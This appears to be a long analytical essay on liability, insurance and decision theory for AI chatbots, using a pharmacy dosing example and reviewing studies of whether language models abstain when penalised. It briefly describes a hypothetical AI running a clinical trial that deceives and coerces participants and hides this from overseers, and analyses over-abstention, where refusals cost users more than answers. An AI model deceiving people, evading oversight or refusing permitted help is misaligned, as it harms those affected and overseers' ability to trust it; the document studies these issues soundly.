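Negligence can lose its advantage here. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that a careless firm can avoid paying by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In the example, one accident in five would have happened even with testing and referral. If the firm pays only for the other four, carelessness costs it 0.04*y* instead of 0.05*y*, and the threshold goes back up to $500,000. A chatbot's operator might find this defence easier to use than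 a driver would, because it can rerun the parent's question with the safeguard on and check whether the chatbot still gives the wrong dose.

The precautions discussed so far make accidents rarer, but others make them less serious. Suppose the chain could spend $20,000 on a system that spots wrong doses within minutes and telephones the parent, reducing the harm from $1,000,000 to $400,000 without changing the 5% chance of an accident. An accident would bankrupt a firm worth $300,000 with or without the system, so the firm gains nothing by buying it. By Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's formula, a firm would need $800,000 in assets before the system was worth buying. Poorly funded operators therefore have the least reason to buy equipment that limits the damage from an accident.

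The $500,000 threshold assumes that taking care doesn't reduce the firm's assets, as when care consists of effort. If the firm pays for care in cash, a victim can no longer collect that $20,000, which makes care slightly cheaper for the firm. In the example, the discount is 1% of $20,000, or $200, and the strict-liability threshold falls only to $495,000. But Miceli and Segerson (2002) show in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that the discount can be large enough to make some firms under strict liability spend more on care than it is worth. Poorer firms therefore tend to take less care, but this tendency is reliable mainly where accidents are rare.

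### Firms that nobody makes pay

A rich firm can also escape liability if nobody traces the harm to it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the *disappearing defendant*. Let *q* be the probability that a firm that does harm must pay for it. For a firm with ample assets, care saves only *q* × $40,000 under strict liability, so the firm takes care only if *q* is at least one half. If nobody can find out who runs an AI agent, *q* is zero and the size of the damages makes no difference.

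The two problems can also combine. In the example, a strictly liable firm worth less than $1,000,000 takes care only if *q* times its assets is at least $500,000. A firm worth $800,000 would take care if it were certain to have to pay, and a much richer firm would take care with a 60% chance of having to pay. But for a firm worth $800,000 with a 60% chance of having to pay, the product is only $480,000, so it takes no care.

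The textbook remedy is to raise the damages. If only one victim in four succeeds, a court can award four times the harm, so that the firm's expected payment again equals the harm. But in the example the award would be $4,000,000, and the firm would need at least $2,000,000 in assets for the threat to change its behavior. Raising damages therefore works on large firms that hide harm, but much less well on small ones.

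Victims often know who harmed them but have no reason to sue. Shavell gives an example in which a firm could spend $1 to reduce the chance of a $100 loss from certainty to 1%. Suing would cost the victim $200, so nobody sues, the firm doesn't spend the dollar, and the victim loses $100. If the firm knew that victims would sue regardless, it would spend the dollar, lawsuits would be rare, and the total expected cost would be $4. A chatbot can cause this kind of harm on a large scale. If its advice costs 10,000 customers $30 each, the harm totals $300,000, but the operator may never face a lawsuit unless the customers can sue as a group.

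*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) argues that AI legal services have nearly all of these problems at once. Many providers have users accept terms of service that waive the provider's liability and describe the product as "legal information" or "self-help", even when it in effect gives advice. A user who gets past the waiver has to prove that the system was at fault and that its error caused the loss, which takes expensive experts. Many providers are young companies with little money and thousands of users, so one systematic error could do far more damage than they could pay for. The users turned to an AI system because they couldn't afford a lawyer, so they can't afford one to sue the provider either.

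The same article, however, gives an example in which AI makes a small claim worth bringing. An airline refuses to refund a passenger's $50 ticket, and a lawyer would charge $500 to help, but an AI adviser charges only $10. Cheaper legal help could therefore leave fewer harms too small to sue over, including harms caused by other companies' chatbots. But the passenger may not know that courts have penalised people for citing cases that an AI system invented, and such a penalty could exceed the price of the ticket.

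### When insurance sharpens care and when it dulls it

Amir and colleagues propose that AI legal services carry liability insurance. Insurance would compensate victims, but it might also make a firm less careful, since the firm has less to fear from accidents its insurer pays for. In Shavell's analysis, the effect of insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the firm is.

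The firm worth $300,000 took no care when uninsured. Suppose the law requires it to insure against the full $1,000,000, and the insurer charges a premium equal to its expected payout. If the insurer can check for testing and referral, the premium is $50,000 without them and $10,000 with them. Spending $20,000 on testing and referral cuts the firm's premium by $40,000, so it takes care. The premium makes the firm respond to the full harm, although it could never have paid for that harm itself.

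If the insurer can't tell whether the firm takes care, it charges the same premium either way, and the fully insured firm loses nothing in an accident. The firm therefore takes no care, and neither would a firm worth $2,000,000 that had been careful before it was fully covered. The insurer can restore some of the incentive by making the firm pay the first part of each loss, called the *deductible*. But by the earlier arithmetic, under strict liability the deductible would have to be at least $500,000 for the firm to take care, which is more than the small firm owns.

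The firm in the example wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily. It expects to lose $15,000 a year (5% of $300,000) if it is uninsured and careless, but would pay $30,000 a year for care and the premium if it were insured and careful. Of that premium, 70% would cover losses above $300,000, which the firm would never have paid without insurance. So insurance has to be compulsory to reach the firms that most need it.

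Instead of requiring liability insurance, a regulator could bar any firm worth less than, say, $500,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains that this is a blunter measure because it also keeps out small firms whose services would do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance is better when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, but it may be worse when they can't, because an asset requirement doesn't weaken the incentives of the firms it lets in. In some of those cases, it is better for the law to forbid liability insurance altogether.

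Amir and colleagues want insurers to audit AI legal services continuously, sample their answers, study complaints, and raise the premiums of those that perform badly. They suggest starting with errors that are easy to establish, such as missed filing deadlines. In one illustration, an AI error gets a user's $5,000 claim dismissed. The insurer pays the user in full and recovers a $1,000 deductible from the provider. If premiums didn't respond to care, the provider would consider only a fifth of the loss when deciding how careful to be, so most of its incentive to take care depends on the insurer's audits.

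Insurers may find a chatbot easier to check than a company's staff training. Shavell thought that insurers could easily verify that a company had installed a safety device, but not how well it had trained its operators. A chatbot is more like the device, because an insurer can put the same thousand questions to it every week. But this works only for common errors. If the chatbot goes badly wrong once in 100,000 questions, a test of a thousand random ones will miss the problem about 99 times in 100. Insurance therefore looks better suited to common mistakes than to rare disasters.

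### Developer or operator

A chatbot that owns nothing is the extreme case of a judgment-proof injurer. The usual remedy when an injurer can't pay is *vicarious liability*, under which somebody with control over the injurer pays instead. Shavell's two main reasons for it are that the person in control often knows more about how to prevent the harm, and has assets that the injurer lacks. Both reasons apply to a company that uses a chatbot. Together they support the common argument's conclusion on economic grounds, regardless of what a machine is or whether anyone could punish it. But the pharmacy chain and the developer both have some control over the chatbot.

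An old rule of thumb from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi places liability on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply. If the chain can prevent wrong doses with a $20,000 filter and the developer would need $50,000 of retraining, the chain should be liable. But if a hundred chains use the same model, the developer's $50,000 replaces $2,000,000 of filters, and the developer should be liable. The least-cost avoider can therefore change as more chains adopt a model, even if the accident is the same.

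Shavell notes that the rule works only if either party could prevent the accident alone. Often both have to act. Suppose that a wrong dose causes $1 million of harm, that its chance is 5% if neither party acts, 3% if one does and 1% if both do, and that acting costs each of them $15,000. Each precaution prevents $20,000 of expected harm, so both are worth taking. But if the parties are strictly liable and split the damages equally, acting saves each of them only $10,000 in expected damages, so neither acts. If one party has to pay all the damages, the other has no reason to act.

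A negligence rule solves this particular problem. If the developer has taken proper care and the chain has not, the chain alone faces an expected liability of $30,000 (a 3% chance of $1,000,000), so it would rather spend the $15,000 on care. The developer faces the same choice. The two firms could also solve the problem by contract, since firms that plan together will take every precaution that reduces their joint costs. But this requires them to bargain freely over precautions each can check, which a small pharmacy does not do when it clicks "accept" on a large developer's standard terms.

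*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to systems with many suppliers and concludes that any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in prevention. In its example, the person who approves the last step is exposed, but the designer of the memory or document-retrieval component that caused the error is not.

Some legal scholars would divide liability according to the details of the incident. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts read the system's logs to find out who chose the step that did the harm. If a user set only the goal and the system chose the means, liability would tend to fall on whoever built or deployed the system without proper limits. A professional who relies on the system's advice would have a duty to check it, provided that the system showed its sources and its uncertainty. If the system presented a guess as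 an established fact, liability would shift towards the developer. The liability of a pharmacist who approves the chatbot's doses would therefore depend partly on what the screen showed, which gives the developer a reason to show the system's uncertainty instead of hiding it.

The law is unsettled. Yao reports that California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomy as a defence in itself, but leaves open how they should divide liability. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides liability between developers and deployers by their relative fault, though only in discrimination cases about important decisions. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both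 operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, in criminal as well as civil law. Criminal liability can deter managers even when their company has too little money for damages to matter, because they could go to prison. The Trump administration also favours liability over new safety rules, but Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays when an agent does damage that its user never asked for.

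### Harm larger than any company could pay for

Every company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. In the example, a firm worth $300,000 behaves the same way whether the harm is $1,000,000 or $1 billion, since it loses $300,000 in both cases. The same is true of the largest AI developers if their systems might, for instance, help terrorists build a biological weapon. Damages would bankrupt the company long before they covered the harm, and the worst disasters might leave no court to award them.

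Weil's answer is to make companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add *punitive damages*, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the catastrophe the company risked. In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that comes to $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000.

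If companies expected such awards, they would have a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk now. But the $2 billion equals the expected harm only if every deployment as risky as this one ends in a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion, by the same reasoning as for the disappearing defendant, and few companies could pay that either. Partly for this reason, Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or investors willing to put up the money instead, couldn't deploy.

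Weil concedes that American law is an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the victims' losses. In the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to one. Legislatures could change these rules, and Weil would prefer that to waiting for courts to do so, because a penalty affects companies' behavior only if they know about it in advance.

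Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worry that courts will move too slowly, that overconfident developers will ignore the threat, and that strict liability will hold back innovation. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, earlier and with less information than a jury that has seen how a system failed. This is a fair point about information, but it doesn't address overconfidence. A developer that is sure its system is safe will expect no punitive damages, however large the law makes them. Compulsory insurance addresses this better, because the insurer's estimate of the risk then matters too.

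The most serious difficulty is that the scheme depends on near misses. If a system is likely to behave well until it does something catastrophic, no smaller case reaches a jury. Weil admits this, and in a discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* also accepts a related objection that companies might learn to prevent the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large risk. Weil proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the small failure is linked to the large risk, so that a company gains most from precautions that reduce both. A jury would then have to estimate that link as well as the 0.2%.

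*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) similarly argues that punitive damages would send companies a noisy and indirect signal about which risks to reduce. It proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they pose. In Shavell's terms, this resembles a tax on expected harm, which is useful when firms can't pay for the harm itself. A company with $100,000 can't pay for a $1,000,000 accident, but it can pay $10,000 in advance for a 1% chance of causing one. For Weil's clinical trial system, the charge would be $2 billion, due whether or not anything went wrong.

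*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes copying the rules for nuclear power instead. Only developers would be liable for AI catastrophes, and their liability would be strict but capped so that private insurers could afford to cover it. The paper answers the objection that a cap weakens incentives by arguing that a company's assets cap its liability anyway. Weil thinks this arrangement suits a technology that regulators already know how to make safe, which AI is not, and that above the cap it compensates victims without deterring anyone. Making only developers liable would also remove operators' reason to do their part, as in the two-party example.

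Weil's scheme has an advantage if near misses are common, because a jury sets the damages after seeing a real failure. If near misses are rare, only a charge imposed in advance can address the risk, and the government has to set it with little evidence. Either way, someone has to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and Weil has asked AI safety researchers to develop better methods for doing that.

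## Decision theory: when a system should abstain, and whose costs decide

Liability can give the pharmacy chain a reason to send doubtful questions to a pharmacist, but somebody still has to decide how doubtful a question must be to be referred. If the chatbot is 80% likely to have the right dose, should it state the dose or refer the parent? Decision theory is a way to choose by comparing the average result of each option.

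### The basic rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and abstaining earns 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Answering is worthwhile when this is at least zero, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*, and *L* is the *error penalty*. The table applies the rule to a chatbot that is 80% likely to be right.

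| Error penalty *L* | Confidence threshold | Average score from answering at 80% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also calculate that a wrong choice loses (1 + *L*) times the distance between *p* and the threshold. In the last row, that is 10 × 0.1, or one point. Misjudging a case close to the threshold therefore loses few points.

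When wrong answers carry no penalty, even a wild guess is worth making. Most exams don't penalize wrong answers, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models don't either, so developers who want high scores produce models that guess. The researchers propose stating in each question the confidence threshold *t* and the matching penalty for a mistake, *t*/(1 − *t*).

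A grader can get the same threshold without penalising anything. In a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that an error penalty of *L* has the same effect on guessing as a reward of *L*/(1 + *L*) for abstaining. If abstaining earns three quarters of a point and a mistake earns nothing, it pays to guess only when more than 75% sure. So the rule doesn't depend on punishment, only on the gaps between the three scores. (A company would notice the difference, since one scheme costs it money and the other pays it, and that could affect whether it offers a chatbot at all.)

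### Chow's reject option

The rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived it for pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes, such as images of handwriting into letters. The system finds the most probable class and rejects the input if the probability of that class is below a threshold.

In the usual notation, an error costs 1, a rejection costs *c* and a right answer costs 0, so the threshold is 1 − *c*. A rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to an error penalty of 4, and both give a threshold of 0.8. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses the penalty of 4 to grade commercial chatbots that answer from a set of documents.

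For a yes-or-no question, the better guess is always at least 50% likely to be right, so a penalty of 1 or less never makes abstaining worthwhile. A question about a dose has many possible answers, and the best guess might be only 20% likely to be right.

Chow also worked out how many errors each extra rejection prevents. The first rejections prevent the most, and later ones prevent fewer and fewer, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. Suppose the chain refers every question on which the chatbot is less than 60% likely to be right. The next hundred questions it could refer are just above that threshold, so referring them would prevent about 40 wrong answers and withhold about 60 right ones. At a threshold of 95%, another hundred referrals would prevent about 5 wrong answers and withhold about 95 right ones. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls the right answers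 that a system withholds "lost value".

Medicine has its own version of the rule, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975. *How do physicians decide to treat* explains that when a doctor suspects a sore throat is a streptococcal infection, there must be some probability of infection at which giving antibiotics and withholding them are equally good. Above that probability, the doctor should treat. The threshold is low when treatment does far more good to the sick than harm to the healthy. For example, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes a common recommendation to perform advanced surgery when a tumour has at least a 10% chance of being malignant, which implies that operating on a malignant tumour does nine times as much good as operating on a benign one does harm. In the last row of the table, the harm is nine times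 the benefit, so the threshold is 90%.

### What abstaining costs

The discussion so far has assumed that abstaining costs nothing, which is rarely true. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) studies software that looks for defects in drone photographs of power lines. It includes the cost of sending a photograph to a person for review, and notes that setting this cost to zero makes refusals free.

Let *B* be the benefit of a right answer, *H* the harm of a wrong one and *C* the cost of abstaining. Answering is better when

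*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* ≥ −*C*,

which gives

*p* ≥ (*H* − *C*)/(*B* + *H*).

When *B* = 1, *H* = *L* and *C* = 0, this reduces to the basic rule. If abstaining is at least as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero or less, so the system should always answer.

Suppose *B* = 1 and *H* = 9. During the day a pharmacist picks up the phone at once, so *C* is close to zero and the threshold is about 0.9. At midnight nobody picks up, and the parent has to take a feverish child to hospital to ask about a dose. If that makes *C* = 4, the threshold falls to 0.5, and a chatbot that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because answering loses 1 point on average and refusing loses 4.

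A threshold of 0.5 for a child's medicine sounds reckless because most people would put the harm of a wrong dose well above 9. If the harm were 99, the midnight threshold would be 0.95.

Abstaining too often can cost more than never abstaining. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day, because water that warm can harm migrating salmon. The study assumed that missing a warm day costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and asking an expert costs 1. One rule sent 75% of days to the expert and caught 93% of the model's errors, at an average cost of 1.24 a day. A rule that never asked the expert, but treated missed warm days as worse than false alarms, cost 0.60 a day. Chow's rule sent 31% of days to the expert and cost 0.42 a day.

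People who set thresholds often don't do this calculation. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports that medical thresholds have generally not followed from Pauker and Kassirer's result, and that machine-learning researchers commonly use 0.5 by convention. It also discusses an American cancer guideline that recommends preventive treatment instead of annual surveillance once predicted risk exceeds 1.7%. The guideline uses this threshold regardless of a patient's age or health, although both may change how much harm a wrong decision does.

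In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm, but that this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The pharmacy chain knows much more about these than the developer does, including whether a pharmacist is on duty. That is a good reason to let the operator set the threshold, provided it has an incentive to set it correctly.

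### When the operator bears only part of the costs

The chain will tend to choose the threshold that suits its own costs. Suppose it receives the whole benefit *B*, but bears only a share *s* of the harm and a share *r* of the cost of abstaining. Its own threshold is then

(*sH* − *rC*)/(*B* + *sH*).

The table works this out for *B* = 1 and *H* = 9.

| Cost of abstaining *C* | Operator's share of harm *s* | Operator's share of abstention cost *r* | Operator's threshold | Best threshold overall |
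|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | any | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.1 | any | 0.47 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | any | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When abstaining has no downside, full liability gives the right result. If only one injured family in ten collects damages, the chain bears a tenth of the harm and has the chatbot answer any question it is more than about 47% likely to get right. If nobody can collect, the chain has it answer everything. The threshold always rises with the share of the harm the chain bears, which supports the claim in premise 4 that the prospect of a sanction makes operators abstain when unsure.

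The last row is the midnight case, with an operator that pays for every wrong dose and for none of the refusals. The operator uses a threshold of 0.9 when 0.5 would be best. Whenever the chatbot is between 50% and 90% likely to be right, it refuses although answering would do less harm on average, which is called *over-abstention*. Raising the chain's share of the harm can't fix this, because that share is already 100%. At 80%, each refusal spares the chain an expected loss of 1 and causes the parent a loss of 4.

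Accountability therefore produces the right amount of abstention only if the operator also bears the losses caused by refusing. It may bear some of them through the market, when parents who get no help take their business elsewhere. A regulator could also charge the chain for referrals that nobody picked up. Weil's proposal to subsidise benefits that firms can't collect would also work, at least in theory. An extra 8 points for each right answer would lower the chain's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5.

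One exception is an operator that bears one ninth of the harm and none of the cost of refusing, which also arrives at 0.5 because its two distortions cancel out. Weak liability is still a poor remedy for over-abstention, because the same one-ninth share also gives 0.5 during the day, when the threshold should be 0.9, and leaves the chain with much less reason to pay for a more accurate chatbot.

The formula also counts the whole benefit as the operator's, but the operator of a free chatbot doesn't earn all of it. If the chain receives only a tenth of the benefit, its threshold with full liability and free abstention is about 0.99 instead of 0.9. If the operator has equal shares of the benefit, the harm and the cost of refusing, the shares cancel and the operator chooses the right threshold, even if each share is only 1%. So when the system abstains depends on the relative sizes of the shares,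 though the operator will spend less on making it accurate if they are all small.

Something similar can happen inside the company. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* bases a doctor's threshold on two kinds of regret, over failing to give a necessary treatment and over giving a harmful one. If the chain disciplines pharmacists for wrong doses but never looks at refusals, a pharmacist who sets the chatbot's threshold has far more to regret from an answer than from a refusal, which leads to what people in medicine call defensive behaviour.

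Over-abstention can also mean not using the system at all. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, model a doctor who can consult an AI tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. A 2024 US rule against discrimination through clinical algorithms inspired the model. The doctor may be liable if she follows a wrong recommendation for one of these patients, but she faces no such liability for not consulting the tool. As liability rises from zero, she consults it for fewer of the patients the rule is meant to protect.

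At higher levels of liability, the effect reverses. The developer starts to lose business, so it invests in accuracy for the disadvantaged group or switches to a model that is equally accurate for both groups, and the doctor uses the tool more again. The confidence threshold takes the system's accuracy as given, whereas here the operator's liability leads the developer to improve it. But this happens only if the developer responds, and until then patients in the disadvantaged group get less help from the tool. The result is purely theoretical, and the model leaves out ordinary malpractice suits.

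### What the rule needs from the system

The operator can't apply a threshold of 0.9 unless it knows when the chatbot is 90% likely to be right. This requires *calibration*, which means that a system's reported confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the chatbot reports 90% confidence on questions that it gets right only 70% of the time. With a penalty of 9, it answers them and loses an average of 2 points per question, whereas it would lose none by refusing. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in four leading models.

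To abstain usefully, a system must be more confident on the questions it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong, and calibration doesn't guarantee this. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but a 90% threshold would make it refuse them all.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, to apply the rule, the system only has to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

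High stakes make even this difficult, however, because they push the threshold towards the extremes, where there are few errors to learn from. In the river example, if the expert is always right, the model should ask for help when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1% on a predicted safe day, or 33% on a predicted warm day. Yu and colleagues trained a separate program to estimate that chance from several signals, using 1,195 days, on about 98 of which the model was wrong. The program ranked the days by risk slightly better than plain confidence did, but following it cost 0.57 a day, against 0.42 for Chow's rule. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of estimating risks near 1% from so few examples.

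Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, ask what to do when the probabilities may be somewhat wrong. In their example, doctors should treat anyone whose true risk is above 5%, and a patient has a predicted risk of 4%. If the prediction is too low, leaving the patient untreated could do much more harm than an unnecessary treatment, so it makes sense to treat. They recommend the threshold that minimises the worst possible loss from such errors, which is more cautious when one kind of mistake is sufficiently worse than the other. By the same reasoning, the chain should set its daytime threshold a little above 0.9. At midnight it would have no reason to adjust its threshold of 0.5, because mistakes in either direction are then equally bad.

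A system may also receive questions unlike anything in its training. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection*, for cases that could plausibly go either way, from *novelty rejection*, for unfamiliar ones. A model may assign high confidence to wrong answers in unfamiliar cases, so its confidence is a poor guide there. Yu and colleagues added a check for unfamiliar conditions and tried it at ten other river stations. It flagged every day, so the experts would have had to do all the work.

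Code outside the model can apply the threshold. Wang and colleagues found that models often failed to act on their own stated confidence, but that their scores improved when a later check withheld answers whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. The pharmacy chain could add this check in a few lines of code, without changing the model's weights.

### What the rule needs from the setting

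A system that abstains also needs a next step. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes a system for cars that receive hazard warnings from other vehicles. A car that remained unsure and did nothing missed more hazards than one that had to decide immediately. Cars that waited for more reports, then made a best guess if they were still unsure, missed fewer hazards and took fewer needless detours.

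When the question goes to a person, the cost of abstaining depends on how good that person is at answering it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor who would take over such cases is even worse at them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. Madras et al. use the term *learning to defer* for training a model to take the next decision-maker's ability into account, and show that Chow's fixed cost is the special case in which that decision-maker does equally well on every question.

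Suppose that in the pharmacy example *B* is still 1 and *H* is still 9, and that each referral takes up pharmacist time worth 0.3 points. If the pharmacist gets 98% of the referred questions right, a referral is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 − 0.3, or 0.5 points. Abstaining now produces a gain, so *C* is −0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.95. If she is exhausted and gets only 85% right, a referral loses 0.8 points and the threshold falls to 0.82. A chatbot that is 88% likely to be right should therefore refer the question when she is 98% accurate but answer it itself when she is exhausted.

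The pharmacist can also take only so many calls. Yu and colleagues show that when review is limited, the best policy is to refer the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each additional reviewer is worth less than the one before. If a chain sets its threshold without considering how many pharmacists it has, parents may end up waiting on hold. Those waits raise the cost of every further referral and lower the threshold the chain should use.

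## Experiments on models: do penalties make them abstain?

If the pharmacy chatbot loses 9 points for a wrong dose and earns 1 for a right one, it should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Several research teams have tested whether real models do this. None of the models had anything to lose, so the experiments are relevant to premise 2, that an agent nobody can sanction has no reason to be careful.

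There are two ways to apply a penalty to a model. The pharmacy chain can write it into the chatbot's instructions, which leaves the weights unchanged and works only if the model responds to the stated penalty. Or the developer can use it to score answers, either during training or when choosing which version to release, in which case the penalty doesn't have to appear in the model's input.

### Why models guess by default

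Some guessing comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors about facts with no pattern behind them, even if every sentence in the training data is true. Birthdays are an example, because nothing about a person's name helps to predict their birthday. Under simplifying assumptions, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

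A model can avoid such errors by declining to answer, and later stages of training could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues think this training has only partly worked because most tests don't penalise wrong answers. On such a test, a guess with any chance of being right scores more on average than "I don't know", which scores nothing. Guessing is therefore a *dominant strategy* in game theory terms, meaning it is best whatever the model believes about the answer.

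"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten tests used on popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use scores like these to choose data, methods and which versions to release, so a habit of guessing can survive even if nobody at the company wants it.

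Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured this habit in *Wrong with Confidence*, using 142 factual questions, each asked both in full and with the key detail removed. A question about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, became one about which tribe "this chief" led. Five open models asked for the missing detail about a third of the time and otherwise answered as if the question were complete. Across both versions of the questions, three quarters of the wrong answers contained no "I think" or "might". If a parent asked such a model about a dose and forgot to mention the child's age, it could easily give one without expressing any doubt.

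### Penalties stated in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how wrong answers will be scored. Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of early 2026, using 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts such as when a Mexican politician was vice president. In some runs the prompt contained only the question. In others, the researchers added a line that told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below a given threshold, and stated the credit for abstaining. These instructions were equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

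They also tried to reduce errors with a simple check. The model answers the question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they don't, the system replies "I don't know". In each cell of the table, the first score is for the model alone and the second is for the model with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a penalty of 1, not stated | Score with a penalty of 1, stated |
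|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rule stated, GPT-5 alone got 49% of the questions right and about 44% wrong. With the check, it got 42% right and about 14% wrong, which is 7 fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Most users would welcome that exchange. But GPT-5's score on an ordinary leaderboard falls from 0.49 to 0.42, which gives developers who want to rank first a reason to leave the check out. When the question states a penalty of 1, the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

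The table also shows that all four models scored better when the researchers stated the penalty without adding the check, by between 0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Grok 4. The points had no consequences for the models, since nobody retrained them on the results. So a model can respond to a stated penalty even when it has nothing at stake, which counts against premise 2.

In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but the increase was much too small. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check. Each would have done better by refusing every question, which scores zero.

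In RiskEval, a test published in January 2026, Wang and colleagues found that penalties had almost no effect on whether models abstained. They tested ten models on very hard expert questions, graduate-level science and school arithmetic, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should be 99% sure before it answers. Yet even on the expert questions, where the models were usually wrong, they answered nearly everything. A second version of the prompt told the models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if it was too low, but this changed very little.

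The models' stated confidence also stayed the same as the penalty rose. That part is correct, because the cost of a mistake doesn't change the chance of making one. But the models did not act on their confidence, which is why their scores improved when the researchers applied the optimal rule afterwards. With penalties of 10 or more on the expert questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to just below zero. (These scores are divided by one plus the penalty, to make different penalties comparable.)

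All ten models improved in this way, but even with the rule they all scored below zero, which is worse than refusing every question. They scored this badly because they were overconfident, and a threshold can't do much when stated confidence is so inaccurate. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence was off by about 84 percentage points on average.

### Why the two studies disagree

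The prompts may explain part of the difference. In the Kalai test, the added line stated the threshold. RiskEval gave only the points, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 100 means a threshold of 99%. The RiskEval prompt also asked for "your best answer", which may have encouraged the models to answer. Whether the rule mentions a penalty for errors or a reward for abstaining probably matters less, since Kalai and colleagues got similar scores with both in a small test.

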